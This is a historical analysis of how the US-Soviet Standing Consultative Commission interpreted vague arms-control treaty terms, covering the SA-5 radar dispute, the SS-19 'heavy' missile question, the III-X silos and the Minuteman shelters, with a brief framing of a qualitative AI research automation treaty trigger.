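# Arms Control Commissions as Interpreters of Vague Treaty Terms, and Whether One Could Interpret an AI Research Automation Trigger

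## What the commissions are and what they may decide

An arms control commission is a standing body in which the parties to a treaty meet, usually in private, to work out how the treaty applies and to raise doubts about each other's conduct. It has no judges and takes no votes, so it can do only what its members agree to. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) in 1972, and most of their later nuclear treaties established a similar body.

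Much of the commissions' work was routine, such as setting rules for dismantling missile silos and handling notices that the dismantling was done. But the treaties also contained words that nobody had fully defined, such as "heavy" or "significantly", and eventually a radar or missile appeared that might or might not fall under one of them. The two governments argued about these cases in the commission, and sometimes agreed there on what the word meant, which let them avoid reopening the treaty.

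### Why the two governments wanted a standing body

The SCC came out of SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in November 1969 and produced two agreements on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight. The Interim Agreement placed a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range offensive missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side monitored the other with its own "national technical means", such as satellites and radars, and promised not to interfere with the other's. This kind of monitoring regularly raises doubts, because a satellite photograph can show a new hole in the ground without showing what the hole is for.

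The negotiators expected questions about compliance. According to a January 1976 paper in the Ford Presidential Library, the American side proposed a forum for them in the second week of the talks. The CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) describes the forum's purpose as resolving problems that "would inevitably arise". In 1979, while the Senate was considering a second SALT treaty, the executive branch supplied a reworked version of the same history in which the problems "might possibly arise". The 1976 wording is surely closer to what the negotiators expected.

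The 1972 agreements were also unfinished. The ABM Treaty required each side to dismantle excess systems "under agreed procedures" that still had to be written.

Soviet motives are harder to document because the available testimony is American. Much of it comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the record of a secret hearing with Sidney Graybeal, US commissioner to the SCC from 1973 to 1976, and his successor, Robert Buchheim. In Buchheim's view, Americans worried about catching the Soviets cheating, while the Soviets worried at least as much about Americans telling the world that they cheated. Both sides therefore had a reason to prefer private discussions.

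### The mandate in Article XIII

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty gives the parties seven tasks to carry out within the SCC, and the Interim Agreement adopts the same list by reference:

- (a) Consider questions about compliance "and related situations which may be considered ambiguous".
- (b) Provide, voluntarily, whatever information either side thinks necessary to assure confidence in compliance. The Americans did this when they showed the Soviets before-and-after photographs of an ABM site they had abandoned in Montana.
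- (c) Consider questions of *unintended* interference with national technical means. The agreements already banned interference, so the adjective let a government complain without alleging bad faith.
- (d) Consider changes in the strategic situation that bear on the treaty.
- (e) Agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM systems.
- (f) Consider proposals for making the treaty more viable, amendments included.
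- (g) Consider proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

Five of the seven items begin with "consider". Only (e) requires the parties to agree on anything, and it concerns dismantling. The list does not mention interpretation. The SCC could still settle the meaning of a term because both parties were represented on it, and once both accepted a reading, neither was left to dispute it. By the treaty's first five-year review, this was an acknowledged part of the SCC's work. In a communiqué, the Standing Consultative Commission (1977) credited its consultations with "clarifying the mutual understanding of the Parties concerning certain provisions". Its agreed statement on what counted as testing "in an ABM mode" followed a year later.

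The phrase about ambiguous situations mattered because it allowed a government to raise something odd before deciding that the other side had broken the treaty. Since a compliance question expressed only a doubt, the other government could explain the activity, or quietly stop it, without confessing to anything. Graybeal stressed to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that both halves of item (a) had been the basis for exchanges in the SCC. But Buchheim pointed out that any query needed some direct or indirect connection to the terms of an agreement, and that simply asking the Soviets what they were doing somewhere "would lead to madness".

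A situation can be ambiguous because the facts are unclear, such as whether a silo is for a missile or a control room. It can also be ambiguous because the treaty's wording is unclear, even when everybody knows the facts. For example, a missile may be plainly bigger than the last one, but the parties may still dispute whether that makes it "heavy". Gathering more intelligence helps only with the first kind of ambiguity.

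SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, would have gone further by deliberately giving the SCC a vague term to interpret. The parties were to decide case by case whether a future aircraft counted as a heavy bomber, based on whether it could do the job "in a manner similar or superior to that of current heavy bombers", using criteria that the SCC would agree on. Graybeal called this a complicated task that had already caused difficulty inside the US government, before anyone had tried it with the Soviets. The United States never ratified SALT II, so the arrangement was never tested. Graybeal thought SALT II gave the SCC its proper role, but he warned in general against negotiators who "solve" a problem by writing that the SCC will work it out.

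### How the SCC worked

The two governments formally established the SCC in a memorandum of 21 December 1972 and adopted nine short paragraphs of Regulations on 30 May 1973. Each side had a commissioner, a deputy and advisers of its choice. The Americans had a civilian commissioner with a general or an admiral as deputy. The Soviets began with a general, G. I. Ustinov, as commissioner and a diplomat, Victor Karpov, as deputy. The SCC met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. The Americans did so in early 1975, to raise compliance questions for the first time. That session lasted about two weeks, the shortest of those dated in the CIA paper, and the longest lasted about eleven.

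The commissioners took turns presiding. When possible, they told each other in advance what they planned to raise, and they could write to each other between sessions. Working groups did the drafting. The Regulations contain no voting rule, which would have been pointless with one commissioner per side, and they provide no neutral chairman or arbitrator to break a deadlock. If the two sides disagreed, the question stayed open. Each government kept its own reading and, as a last resort, its right to withdraw from the agreement.

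The negotiators also had little freedom. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) records a meeting that December in which Graybeal and a Soviet counterpart, V. V. Smolin, spent forty minutes largely on the title and labels of the draft Regulations. Smolin offered to accept paragraph 8 if the Americans conceded on the labels and agreed to initial the text. Graybeal replied that his instructions left him no latitude. Neither man changed his position, and they went back to their delegations.

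Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that compliance took up only a small fraction of the SCC's time and implementation took the rest. Close to half of the compliance discussions concerned American conduct. He thought the Soviets kept it that way by finding something for the Americans to defend whenever Soviet activities began to dominate the agenda. Graybeal regarded only one of the Soviet complaints of his time as real and legitimate, though a Soviet commissioner might have judged the American complaints just as harshly.

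### How a question reached Geneva

On the American side, a question began with the intelligence agencies, which compared what they saw with what the agreements allowed. Graybeal distinguished this "monitoring" from judging that something was a violation, which he left to policy officials. An interagency working group then reviewed the evidence. According to Brookings (2016), the National Security Council ran this stage because arms control involves the State and Defense Departments, the military chiefs, the intelligence agencies and, in those years, a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and none of them could speak for the others. The group gave the President the facts and options, with or without a recommendation. The President decided whether to raise the matter, and the commissioner then received instructions. Buchheim told the senators, "I do not make those decisions." The CIA's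 *US Posture Toward Soviets on SALT Compliance Issues* mentions a meeting of one such group to discuss what Graybeal should say at his September session.

The question stayed at that level after it was raised. *Meeting of the National Security Council* (Kissinger, 1975), the record in the Ford Presidential Library, shows that on 5 March 1975 Kissinger briefed President Ford on four issues that the Americans had just taken to the special session, and on press speculation that the Soviets were "violating" SALT. Ford had opened the meeting by asking about them. Graybeal and Buchheim both believed that questions reached that level just as fast in Moscow, though they inferred this from the replies they got.

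Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether there were guidelines for choosing what to raise. There were essentially none, but Buchheim said that, as a matter of common sense, officials should not expose intelligence sources, raise trivial issues, or spend more on monitoring something than the answer was worth. Otherwise, he thought the process was ad hoc and probably should be. Graybeal added that officials had to think several moves ahead, as in chess, and look at American programmes before they challenged a Soviet one.

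Senator John Glenn objected that an administration that had spent millions of dollars selling a treaty to the public would be reluctant to announce a violation soon afterwards, and that awkward cases would be toned down before they reached the President. Graybeal disagreed. He said anyone who believed in arms control would raise a doubt early, because a neglected one would grow and undermine the agreement. That is good advice, but it does not answer Glenn's objection. Six congressional committees received a record of any understanding reached in the SCC but not the minutes of the working group, so they could not easily tell which questions the executive had decided to drop.

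### The privacy rule

Paragraph 8 of the 1973 Regulations required the SCC to conduct its proceedings in private and barred it from publishing them "except with the express consent of both Commissioners". Buchheim called the rule a sword with two edges because it conflicted with the American preference for openness, but he defended it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He said that the SCC had worked rather well, in substantial part because of privacy, that Congress learned of the results through its committees, and that governments customarily negotiate in private. His more persuasive argument was that people used the word "cheating" to each other's faces in the closed sessions, and that the Soviets tolerated this but would not have done so in public.

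Graybeal agreed that discussions should stay private while an issue was live, but he read paragraph 8 as binding only the SCC as a body, not the governments behind it. He said the Americans had made it clear while negotiating the paragraph, which he called very controversial, that no commissioner held a veto over a government. Washington could publish the SCC's results, or even its proceedings, if it judged that to be in the national interest, though no case had yet tested this.

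The Soviets seemed to take a stricter view of the privacy rule. Before the special session of 1975, several American publications ran articles about "violations" that the SCC was about to discuss. The Soviets objected, apparently most of all to items that seemed to have official backing. In March 1978 they objected again, to a paper on SALT compliance that the US government had released the month before. The Americans replied that they had to keep the public informed. The Soviets did not formally raise the matter again before the 1979 hearing, and the SCC kept meeting, so the privacy rule evidently survived these disclosures.

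It is hard to judge from this testimony how much privacy contributed, because both witnesses had run the American half of the institution they were praising, and one still did. Muskie pointed out a drawback of privacy, which is that when the public hears a specific charge of cheating and then a general assurance that everything has been satisfactorily resolved, it believes the charge.

### Agreed statements, common understandings, unilateral statements and amendments

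The 1972 agreements came with several side texts that carried very different weight. The documents reproduced with the *Interim Agreement* (1972) group these texts by kind.

An agreed statement is a text in which both parties agree how a provision will apply. The heads of the two delegations initialled a dozen on the day of signature. In one, the parties understood that the dimensions of their missile silos would not be "significantly increased" during modernisation.

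In a common understanding, which is less formal, one side states its reading and the other confirms it for the record. On that same day the American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that "significantly increased" meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent, and his counterpart Vladimir Semenov replied that this corresponded to the Soviet understanding. The exchange gave the vague adverb a numerical range without changing the agreement. Other exchanges were less precise. When asked whether the ban on mobile ABM systems covered any launcher or radar that was not permanently fixed, the Soviet delegation answered that there was a general common understanding on the matter.

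A unilateral statement is one party's stated interpretation, and it does not bind the other. The Americans issued one on what they would consider a "heavy" missile because the Soviets had refused to agree on a definition. Graybeal flatly told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Soviet silence did not amount to consent, although some officials had led senators to think it did. Such statements are still useful when a government announces what it will do itself. Senator Jacob Javits gave the example of telling Moscow, before ratification, that the United States would go on sharing nuclear information with its allies, which would make it hard for the Soviets to claim surprise later.

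An amendment changes the treaty and normally needs the same domestic approval as the treaty did, which in the United States means the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The SCC's own agreements fell short of amendments. Graybeal said that its procedures for dismantling launchers, which the two foreign ministers signed in July 1974, were legally binding, yet the executive sent them to Congress only for information, arguing that they added no new obligation "in terms of limits". That reasoning held for dismantling rules but was challenged in the 1990s over a later text. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* recounts that many in Congress insisted this text was an amendment.

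The negotiators of 1972 let the SCC discuss limits on ABM technology that did not exist yet, but it could not adopt them by discussion alone. Under one agreed statement, limits on future ABM systems "based on other physical principles" would be subject to discussion under Article XIII, which covers the SCC, and to agreement under Article XIV, which governs amendments.

Graybeal wanted clear definitions of what the treaty limited, but he did not think the drafters should have defined everything. He thought that too exact a definition encourages the other side to design around it. He was glad that nobody had defined "deliberate concealment measures", because the loose phrase left the Americans freer to challenge whatever worried them. It left the Soviets equally free, and they used it to challenge the shelters that the Americans put over their silos.

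### The successor commissions

The SCC outlived the Soviet Union, and later treaties set up bodies of their own:

- **The enlarged SCC:** Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took part alongside the United States from 1993, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997) records.
- **Special Verification Commission:** the body for the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range.
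- **Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission:** the body for START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces.
- **Bilateral Implementation Commission:** the body for the short Moscow Treaty of 2002 on deployed warheads.
- **Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC):** the US-Russian body for New START, the 2010 successor to START I.

An AI research automation trigger is a treaty clause that brings obligations into effect once AI systems do a stated kind or share of AI research. A qualitative trigger describes that point in words, without a numerical threshold, such as "when AI systems carry out most AI research with little human direction". Two governments could sign that clause and mean different things by "most", "research" and "direction". Much of the evidence would be in laboratories on one side's territory, so doubts about the facts and the wording would arise together, and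 the parties would need an agreed way to settle both.

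## The SA-5 radar and the phrase "tested in an ABM mode"

The ABM Treaty did not limit missiles and radars built to shoot down aircraft, so a country could in principle have evaded it by improving that equipment until it could also stop ballistic missiles. The negotiators wrote Article VI to prevent this. Each side undertook not to make missiles, launchers or radars outside its permitted ABM systems capable of stopping strategic ballistic missiles in flight. It also undertook not to test such equipment "in an ABM mode", a phrase that the treaty does not define.

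The phrase also appears in Article II, under which a missile or radar is an ABM component if any of its type has been tested in an ABM mode. Testing one radar this way could therefore make every radar of that type count as an ABM component, and the treaty allowed those only in a few places.

### Why a tracking radar is ambiguous

The SA-5 was a Soviet surface-to-air missile system for use against aircraft, with a radar that tracked targets. A country that test-fires a ballistic missile points radars at the incoming warhead to measure its flight, which engineers call range instrumentation. A country that wants to shoot the warhead down has to track it too. An outsider who detects an air defence radar following a warhead through re-entry cannot easily tell whether the radar is being used for range instrumentation or missile defence.

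A State Department report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with its 1979 hearing, offered three explanations for what the SA-5 radar was doing. The Soviets might have been seeking precise measurements of their own missile tests, upgrading the SA-5 for missile defence, or collecting data for a new system, possibly one that could defend against both aircraft and missiles.

The Americans had tried to pin the phrase down on 7 April 1972, seven weeks before the signing. They wanted a common understanding but ended up with a unilateral statement, which is reproduced in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It gave examples of events that would count as testing in an ABM mode:

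- A launcher fires an ABM interceptor.
- A missile flies against a target whose trajectory resembles that of a strategic missile, flies in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range, or climbs higher than defence against aircraft would require.
- A radar takes measurements of such a target during re-entry, or takes measurements in conjunction with an ABM test at the same range.

The delegation then exempted radars used "for purposes such as range safety or instrumentation". This undid much of the rule for radars, because instrumentation radars are meant to measure re-entering targets. Whether the rule covered a particular radar depended on why its operators had switched it on, which satellite photographs cannot show.

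The Soviets did not adopt the American examples, but they did agree on the record to the exemption. On 5 May 1972, in reply to an American statement about test ranges, their delegation said that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation.

### From the first signals to the end of the activity

*SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976) contains the most precisely dated account. In it, the White House aide James Connor passed on a Defense Department paper with President Ford's comment that it "may answer responsible critics". Several times during 1973, American intelligence detected a new radar signal, similar to that of the SA-5 radar, during Soviet ballistic missile tests. In April 1974 analysts linked the signal to the missiles' flight and re-entry. By early 1975 they were reasonably confident that the radar was an SA-5 and was tracking strategic missiles.

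The United States raised the matter in the SCC in February 1975, late in the special session. Part of the delay was the time it took to identify the signal. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the government had also held the question back, for what he considered "good and sufficient reasons". The executive branch deleted classified passages from that part of the transcript. In what remains, he stressed getting the facts right before approaching a formal body. He also used the SA-5 as an example when he advised looking at American programmes first. He may have had particular American radars in mind, but nothing left in the transcript confirms it.

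The Americans raised the issue cautiously, telling the Soviets that an SA-5 radar might have been tracking missiles as they re-entered over the Soviet ABM test range near Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan. They asked for clarification at the next regular session, which ran from March to May. The Soviets replied that they had not tested any air defence radar in an ABM mode. They added that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for instrumentation, and indicated that they had been using the SA-5 radar for this purpose.

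The Soviets defended their conduct using the exemption the Americans had set out in 1972. Graybeal recalled that they mentioned the American statement, and he conceded that it "may have hurt us". Buchheim, however, remembered that they avoided citing the statement but described their conduct in terms that carefully matched it.

By then the activity had stopped. According to the paper that Connor passed on, the Americans did not detect it in any missile test after late February 1975, within a few weeks of their raising the issue and before the Soviets had answered. The State Department's 1979 report says the Americans observed the halt shortly after the Soviet reply. Both accounts could be right, since the Americans would have needed several missile tests without the signal to establish that it had stopped.

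In late April the Americans told the Soviets that the tracking had apparently ceased and that they were willing to consider the matter closed. They also said they assumed both sides now agreed that using an operational air defence radar in this way would be inconsistent with Article VI. The Soviets later said the issue had been settled.

Graybeal ranked the SA-5 as the most important to US security of the eight compliance issues the Americans had raised. The State Department thought the immediate danger was small, because the Soviets would have needed much more testing, of a significantly different kind, and visible changes to the rest of the system. The exchange still got the Americans the conduct they wanted without exposing their intelligence sources. But they had assumed that the Soviets shared their reading of Article VI. Nothing in the record shows that the Soviets accepted it, so another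 air defence radar could have started the same argument again.

### The agreed statement of 1 November 1978

The two sides discussed the wording again in the Standing Consultative Commission in 1977 and 1978. On 1 November 1978 the commissioners initialled the *Agreed Statement*, which covers test ranges, the phrase "tested in an ABM mode", and air defence radars at the ranges.

It starts from a general definition. Testing in an ABM mode is testing to find out whether an ABM system, or one of its components, can counter strategic ballistic missiles in flight. Only tests after 26 May 1972 count. A target missile stands in for a strategic one if the relevant part of its flight has the same characteristics. The parties then agreed on specific events for each component:

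- **Missiles.** An interceptor meets the definition if an ABM radar guided it in an interception of a strategic missile, whether or not the interception succeeded. It also meets it if it left an ABM launcher and an ABM radar guided it, even with no target.
- **Launchers.** A launcher meets the definition once it has fired an ABM interceptor.
- **Radars.** A radar meets the definition if it tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, hit or miss. Tracking and guiding an ABM interceptor is also enough. So is tracking a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that is itself guiding an interceptor.

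These criteria are somewhat circular, because the test for a missile depends on an ABM radar and the test for a radar depends on an ABM interceptor. In practice both countries had acknowledged ABM systems to start from, but the circularity would have been a problem with a wholly new design. The parties anticipated one such case, interceptors that needed no ABM radar for guidance, and the SCC would have to discuss and agree on how the term applied to them.

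The radar criteria are narrower than the American version of 1972. Measuring a re-entering target is no longer enough, because the radar must have some connection with an interceptor in flight. The definition also omits the American test based on a missile's altitude. Under this definition alone, the tracking that worried the Americans in 1973 and 1974 would probably not have counted as testing in an ABM mode, unless an ABM radar was guiding an interceptor at the same time.

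The parties dealt with that tracking elsewhere in the text. They agreed not to measure strategic missiles with air defence radars used as instrumentation at test ranges. They also limited the exemption for instrumentation radars to those "constructed and used only as instrumentation equipment", which excluded the SA-5 radar because the Soviets had built it for air defence. The Americans accepted a narrower definition of "tested in an ABM mode", and in return they got a plain prohibition on the conduct that had bothered them, which could be applied without working out the operators' purpose.

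Radars used for early warning, for tracking objects in space or as national technical means were exempt from the term. These radars have to observe missiles to serve those purposes, and both countries wanted to keep them.

The agreed statement's section on test ranges settled a related dispute. In 1972 the Americans had listed Sary Shagan as the only Soviet ABM test range, and the Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected the list. In October 1975 the Soviets installed a new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, where their long-range test missiles landed. The treaty permitted the radar only if Kamchatka was also a test range. The agreed statement lists two ranges for each country, and Kamchatka is one of the Soviet ranges.

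The 1978 text also covers new test ranges, and here the SCC moved a fair distance from the American reading of the treaty. Article IV refers to "additionally agreed" test ranges, which the Americans had taken in 1972 to require prior agreement between the governments. Under the 1978 text, a party must notify the other no later than thirty days after construction of a new range begins. The range counts as "additionally agreed" once the party has given notice and any uncertainties have been cleared up in the SCC. This is a generous interpretation of "agreed", but both governments accepted it, so neither could easily complain.

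### The commissioners' parallel statements

The two governments' commissioners added more detail the same day in identically worded statements, *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) and *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov* (Ustinov, 1978). They described their statements as part of the general understanding between the parties, which would begin using the agreed statement immediately.

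Much of this text concerns where instrumentation radars may stand. It relies on a radar's "potential", which the 1972 agreed statements define as mean emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres. The negotiators had already used a potential of three million as a limit on phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. The SCC borrowed the number:

| Instrumentation radar | Permitted location |
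|---|---|
| Phased-array, potential above three million | ABM test ranges only |
| Phased-array, three million or less, measures strategic missiles | ABM test ranges, or places where strategic missiles land in tests |
| Phased-array, three million or less, does not measure them | Anywhere consistent with the treaty |
| Not phased-array | Anywhere consistent with the treaty |

For example, a phased-array radar with a mean power of 100,000 watts and an antenna of 25 square metres has a potential of 2.5 million. Enlarging the antenna to 40 square metres raises the potential to four million, and the radar is then allowed only at an ABM test range.

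The commissioners also distinguished tracking a missile from having one cross the radar's field of view. Both countries had radars for other purposes, and missiles would sometimes pass in front of them. Buchheim and Ustinov agreed that this would not count as tracking and would not give either side grounds to allege a test in an ABM mode.

They knew this would not cover everything. Under the agreed statement, if doubts arose about an individual radar that tracked strategic missiles, the parties would take them to the SCC and resolve them "on a mutually acceptable basis". The clause has no deadline, and it has no default answer if they fail to agree.

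### Three hypothetical radar tests

Suppose first that an air defence radar at Sary Shagan follows a warhead down to the range while no interceptor is flying and no ABM radar is operating. The radar has not guided anything, so it does not meet the agreed criteria for testing in an ABM mode. But using it as an instrumentation radar would still break the agreed statement, so the Soviets would now be admitting a violation if they gave that explanation, as they did in 1975.

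If an ABM radar guides an interceptor towards the warhead while the air defence radar sends the ABM radar tracking data, the two radars are working in conjunction. The air defence radar has then been tested in an ABM mode, even if the interceptor misses. Under the agreed statement, deploying air defence radars of that type outside the permitted ABM areas and test ranges, for any function, would be inconsistent with the treaty. Such a test would be difficult to prove, because American intelligence might detect both radars operating at once without learning whether any data passed between them, and the parties did not define "in conjunction".

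In a harder case, a warhead crosses the beam of an air defence radar that is far from any test range and scanning for aircraft. If the radar keeps scanning, the commissioners' statements cover it and no compliance question arises. If the beam stays on the warhead for a minute, the radar has arguably begun to track it, although it has guided no interceptor and the rules for test ranges do not apply. The two governments would have to discuss that second situation in the SCC.

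### The 1985 common understanding

The 1978 text contained another rule meant to avoid arguments about what two radars were doing together. Where air defence and ABM components were at the same range, the parties would refrain from "concurrent testing" of them. This left a gap, because a government could say its air defence radar was on only for ordinary duties, such as watching for stray aircraft, and was not being tested.

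The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), which the commissioners signed in Geneva on 6 June, based the restriction on whether air defence components were operating rather than whether they were being tested. Neither side would launch a strategic missile towards an ABM test range, or an ABM interceptor from it, while air defence components there were operating. Intelligence agencies can check this more easily because they need only establish that the equipment was on, not what it was for or whether it was linked to an ABM radar.

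A country may still need to defend its range, so the parties made an exception for a hostile or unidentified aircraft that appears unexpectedly during a launch. The country must then describe the circumstances to the other side within thirty days. If necessary, it will also volunteer more information or consult in the SCC.

The 1985 text put no new limit on weapons, but it did restrict launches that the 1978 rule had arguably permitted. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* quotes an unnamed official of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as saying that this text and another signed with it "break no new ground", which understates the change.

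It also did not end the dispute. In late 1985 Senator Steve Symms, in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, asked Ronald Reagan to upgrade the official finding on Soviet concurrent testing from a "highly probable" violation to a definite one. Symms was a critic of Soviet compliance, but the existing finding was already serious. Agreed definitions had given the Americans a clearer standard, but they still had to establish what had happened at the test range.

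### Graybeal's case for general language

In September 1979, ten months after the SCC defined "tested in an ABM mode," Graybeal used the phrase as his example when he warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee against defining terms too exactly. He was worried about specific quantitative limits. If the treaty had banned tests only above a certain altitude, for example, the Soviets could have tested just below it and said the text allowed it.

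The events of 1975 partly support his argument. The Americans had no agreed definition, but they challenged the SA-5 tracking, and it stopped within weeks. Under a precise rule, the Soviets might have been able to show that they were complying and continue. The history of concurrent testing also fits his argument, since the parties wrote a specific rule in 1978 and had to widen it seven years later.

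But general language had also protected the Soviets. They could say the radar was instrumentation, and the Americans had no agreed text to contradict them. The challenge succeeded because the Soviets chose to stop, which they might not have done for a programme they cared about more. Graybeal objected specifically to numerical limits and still wanted clear definitions.

The 1978 definition mostly avoided the problem he described. It relies on events, such as a radar guiding an interceptor, that are hard to leave out of a realistic test of missile defence. Its one important numerical limit concerns where certain radars may be located. The parties did not sign limits based on missile speed and range until 1997. The SCC also preserved the broader ban. The parties agreed to apply the criteria "taking into account" Article VI(a), which forbids giving air defence equipment the *capability* to counter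 strategic missiles, regardless of how it is tested. A new Soviet radar that avoided the listed events could therefore still have been challenged over its capability.

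## Heavy missiles, silos, shelters and late dismantling under SALT I

General wording served the Americans less well in disputes over offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement restricted "heavy" missiles without defining the word, and the Soviets then deployed one that the Americans considered heavy. The two governments raised the issue of that missile in the SCC, along with some unexplained Soviet silos, the shelters that American crews put over their silos, and a Soviet failure to dismantle old launchers on time. The fullest official account of all four issues is the State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed in 1979.

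### The SS-19 and the word "heavy"

Article II of the Interim Agreement barred each side from converting launchers for light intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) into launchers for heavy ones. Larger missiles can carry more or bigger warheads, and the Americans worried that enough of them could destroy American missiles in their silos. According to a paper in the Ford Library, the United States had succeeded in freezing the number of modern heavy Soviet missiles, such as the SS-9, at 308. The ban on conversion was meant to stop the Soviets from adding to that number by refitting silos built for the smaller SS-11.

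The Americans wanted to define heavy missiles by volume, with the limit at roughly the 70 cubic metres of the SS-11. Graybeal told the senators that the Soviets refused because they knew how big their next missile, the SS-19, would be. On the last day of the talks, the Americans declared unilaterally that they would treat any ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service. According to a declassified paper in the Ford Presidential Library, they never explained what they meant by "significantly", and the Soviets rejected the statement.

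The only agreed limit affecting missile size was therefore the 10 to 15 percent cap on enlarging silos, which was also a compromise. According to the same paper, Brezhnev agreed in Moscow to no increase at all, but another Soviet negotiator, Smirnov, backed away from this the next day. The parties settled on 15 percent but never fully defined whether it applied in every direction or only one.

That omission made a large difference. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows in proportion to its depth but with the square of its diameter:

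- 15 percent deeper: 15 percent more volume.
- 15 percent wider: 1.15², or 32 percent more volume.
- 15 percent deeper and wider: 1.15³, or 52 percent more volume.

Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress in 1972 that the limit allowed the full increase in one dimension, or some combination of the two, but not the full increase in both. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study of the official record, quotes him and adds a difficulty raised by the defence analyst Colin Gray. Compressed air ejects a "cold-launched" missile from its silo, which Gray said could increase the silo's usable diameter by up to half, so a much bigger missile could fit into a silo that had not grown.

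The SS-19 was not cold-launched, but it had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, some 45 percent more than the SS-11 it was replacing. The Soviets had ignored the limit on missile volume, which they had rejected, but American intelligence did not find that they had enlarged the silos beyond the 10 to 15 percent they had accepted.

Graybeal did not think this should have surprised anyone. The negotiators had been worried about the SS-9, and the silo limit did keep the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos. It did nothing about the SS-19, he said, and "no one should have dreamed" that it did. A NATO paper (1973) had similarly described the Interim Agreement as placing no significant constraint on the quality of missiles or launchers apart from silo size. Some members of Congress had understood the agreement differently. When Graybeal went to Capitol Hill as commissioner, he was told that if the SS-19 was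 not a technical violation, it surely violated the agreement "as presented to Congress".

The Soviets first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the Americans did not raise it in the SCC until early 1975. Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's SALT support staff, explained that analysts needed time to work out the missile's volume precisely. Officials also disagreed about how to raise the issue. The Americans eventually told the Soviets that the SS-19 was inconsistent with the 1972 American statement, which was a weaker complaint than saying it broke the agreement.

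The SCC stopped discussing the matter without settling it and left it to the SALT II negotiators, who were already trying to define a heavy missile. Graybeal thought the Americans were likely to "buy the same horse twice" if they negotiated the same point in two places.

SALT II distinguished light missiles from heavy ones by launch-weight, the weight of the whole missile at takeoff, and throw-weight, roughly the weight of what it can deliver. The two sides made the SS-19 the upper limit for new light missiles. Senator Charles Percy said this accepted the Soviet definition of heavy, and he was largely right, since the missile the Americans had complained about now counted as light. In return, the Americans got a ceiling on anything larger, although SALT II never came into force.

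Even then the parties had not agreed on the numbers. The United States announced that it would use 90,000 kilograms for launch-weight and 3,600 kilograms for throw-weight, and the Soviets said nothing. Senator Glenn complained that the Americans were repeating their earlier approach. McCrory replied that the figures applied only to the new light missile the United States might build and were not meant to describe the SS-19.

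### The III-X silos

More careful drafting would not have helped with the silos that the Americans called III-X. Article I of the Interim Agreement banned both sides from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. In 1973 American intelligence found the Soviets digging additional silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile sites. The Heritage Foundation put the total at about 150 and reported that they looked suspiciously like launchers, being cylindrical, with doors that could be blown away and suspension of the kind that protects missiles from shock. If they were launchers, the Soviets had broken the agreement's central promise within about a year. Graybeal ranked the issue second in importance to US security, after the SA-5.

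The Soviets answered that the silos were hardened launch-control facilities, from which crews would command nearby missiles. Nobody disputed that control rooms were allowed and new launchers were banned, so the Americans needed to know what the Soviets were putting in the silos.

The United States kept asking about the silos in the SCC during 1975 and 1976 while its intelligence agencies watched the sites. Early in 1977 it closed the discussion on the basis that the Soviets were using the silos for launch control, and said it would keep watching for anything that might justify reopening it. The published account does not disclose what evidence convinced the United States. The SCC contributed by getting a specific Soviet explanation on the record, which the agencies could test against what they saw.

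The Heritage Foundation accepted most of this. It thought it implausible that the Soviets would try to install 150 illegal missiles, knowing that a programme of that size could not escape notice. But it observed that the new silos might be convertible with little warning, and it asked whether the Soviets had dismantled the control facilities they no longer needed. The State Department had not addressed the question about control facilities, and it did not do so in its 1979 report either.

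### The Minuteman shelters

The Americans had to defend their use of shelters over Minuteman missile silos. Article V of the Interim Agreement prohibited "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification by national technical means, but added that neither side had to change its current construction or overhaul practices. Crews had been putting up the shelters since 1962 to keep the weather off while they worked. Until 1972 these covered 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, when the Americans were modernising the missiles and hardening the silos, they switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

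The Soviets said that using the shelters could be classified as deliberate concealment and should stop. This was the Soviet complaint that Graybeal accepted as legitimate. A Soviet analyst could not tell from a satellite photograph whether the crew under the roof was repairing a silo or enlarging it, and silo dimensions were among the few things the agreement limited.

The Americans said the shelters were meant to protect against the weather. They could also point out that the practice of using shelters began ten years before the agreement, but this argument was weakened by the fact that the shelters the Soviets objected to were almost four times the size of the largest ones in use in 1972.

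Early in 1977 the two sides confirmed their shared view that neither should cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification by national technical means. This moved the discussion away from whether the Americans meant to hide anything. The United States then cut the size of its shelters by almost half, while maintaining that it had always complied. The smaller shelters were still about twice as big as any the crews had used before 1973, and the Soviets said they still impeded verification. The Americans replied that they had done enough.

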